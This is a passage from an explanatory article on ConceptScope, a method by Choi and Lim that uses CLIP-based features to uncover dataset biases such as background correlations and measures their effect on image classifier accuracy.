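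They tested it on datasets with known biases, such as birds that usually appear against a particular background. For each bias, they ranked test images by the corresponding feature and checked the top ten. In two of the datasets, one of birds and one of celebrities' faces, all ten images contained the expected attribute. In a third, harder dataset, 73–74% did, compared with 60–67% for the best earlier method.

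The method also found biases that nobody had labelled. In ImageNet, pictures of bridegrooms often had an East Asian cultural setting, and in the scene dataset SUN397, ice rinks were often in New York City. The method flagged an average of 2.45 such features per class, but this number depends on the cut-off, and a person still has to judge which features matter.

To see whether such biases affect classification, Choi and Lim grouped ImageNet's test images by the strength of the features that define the class and of those that merely accompany it. Across 34 networks, accuracy was generally highest when both kinds were strong and lower when only the defining features were, as in a clear picture of a turtle away from the beach. This suggests that the networks rely partly on the setting, though pictures with unusual settings may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

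ConceptScope can only find features that CLIP represents well, and it detected objects better than textures or emotions. For medical images, Choi and Lim advise retraining the autoencoder or using a more suitable underlying model. An analyst who already has a few images with rulers can start the labelling loop without doing either.
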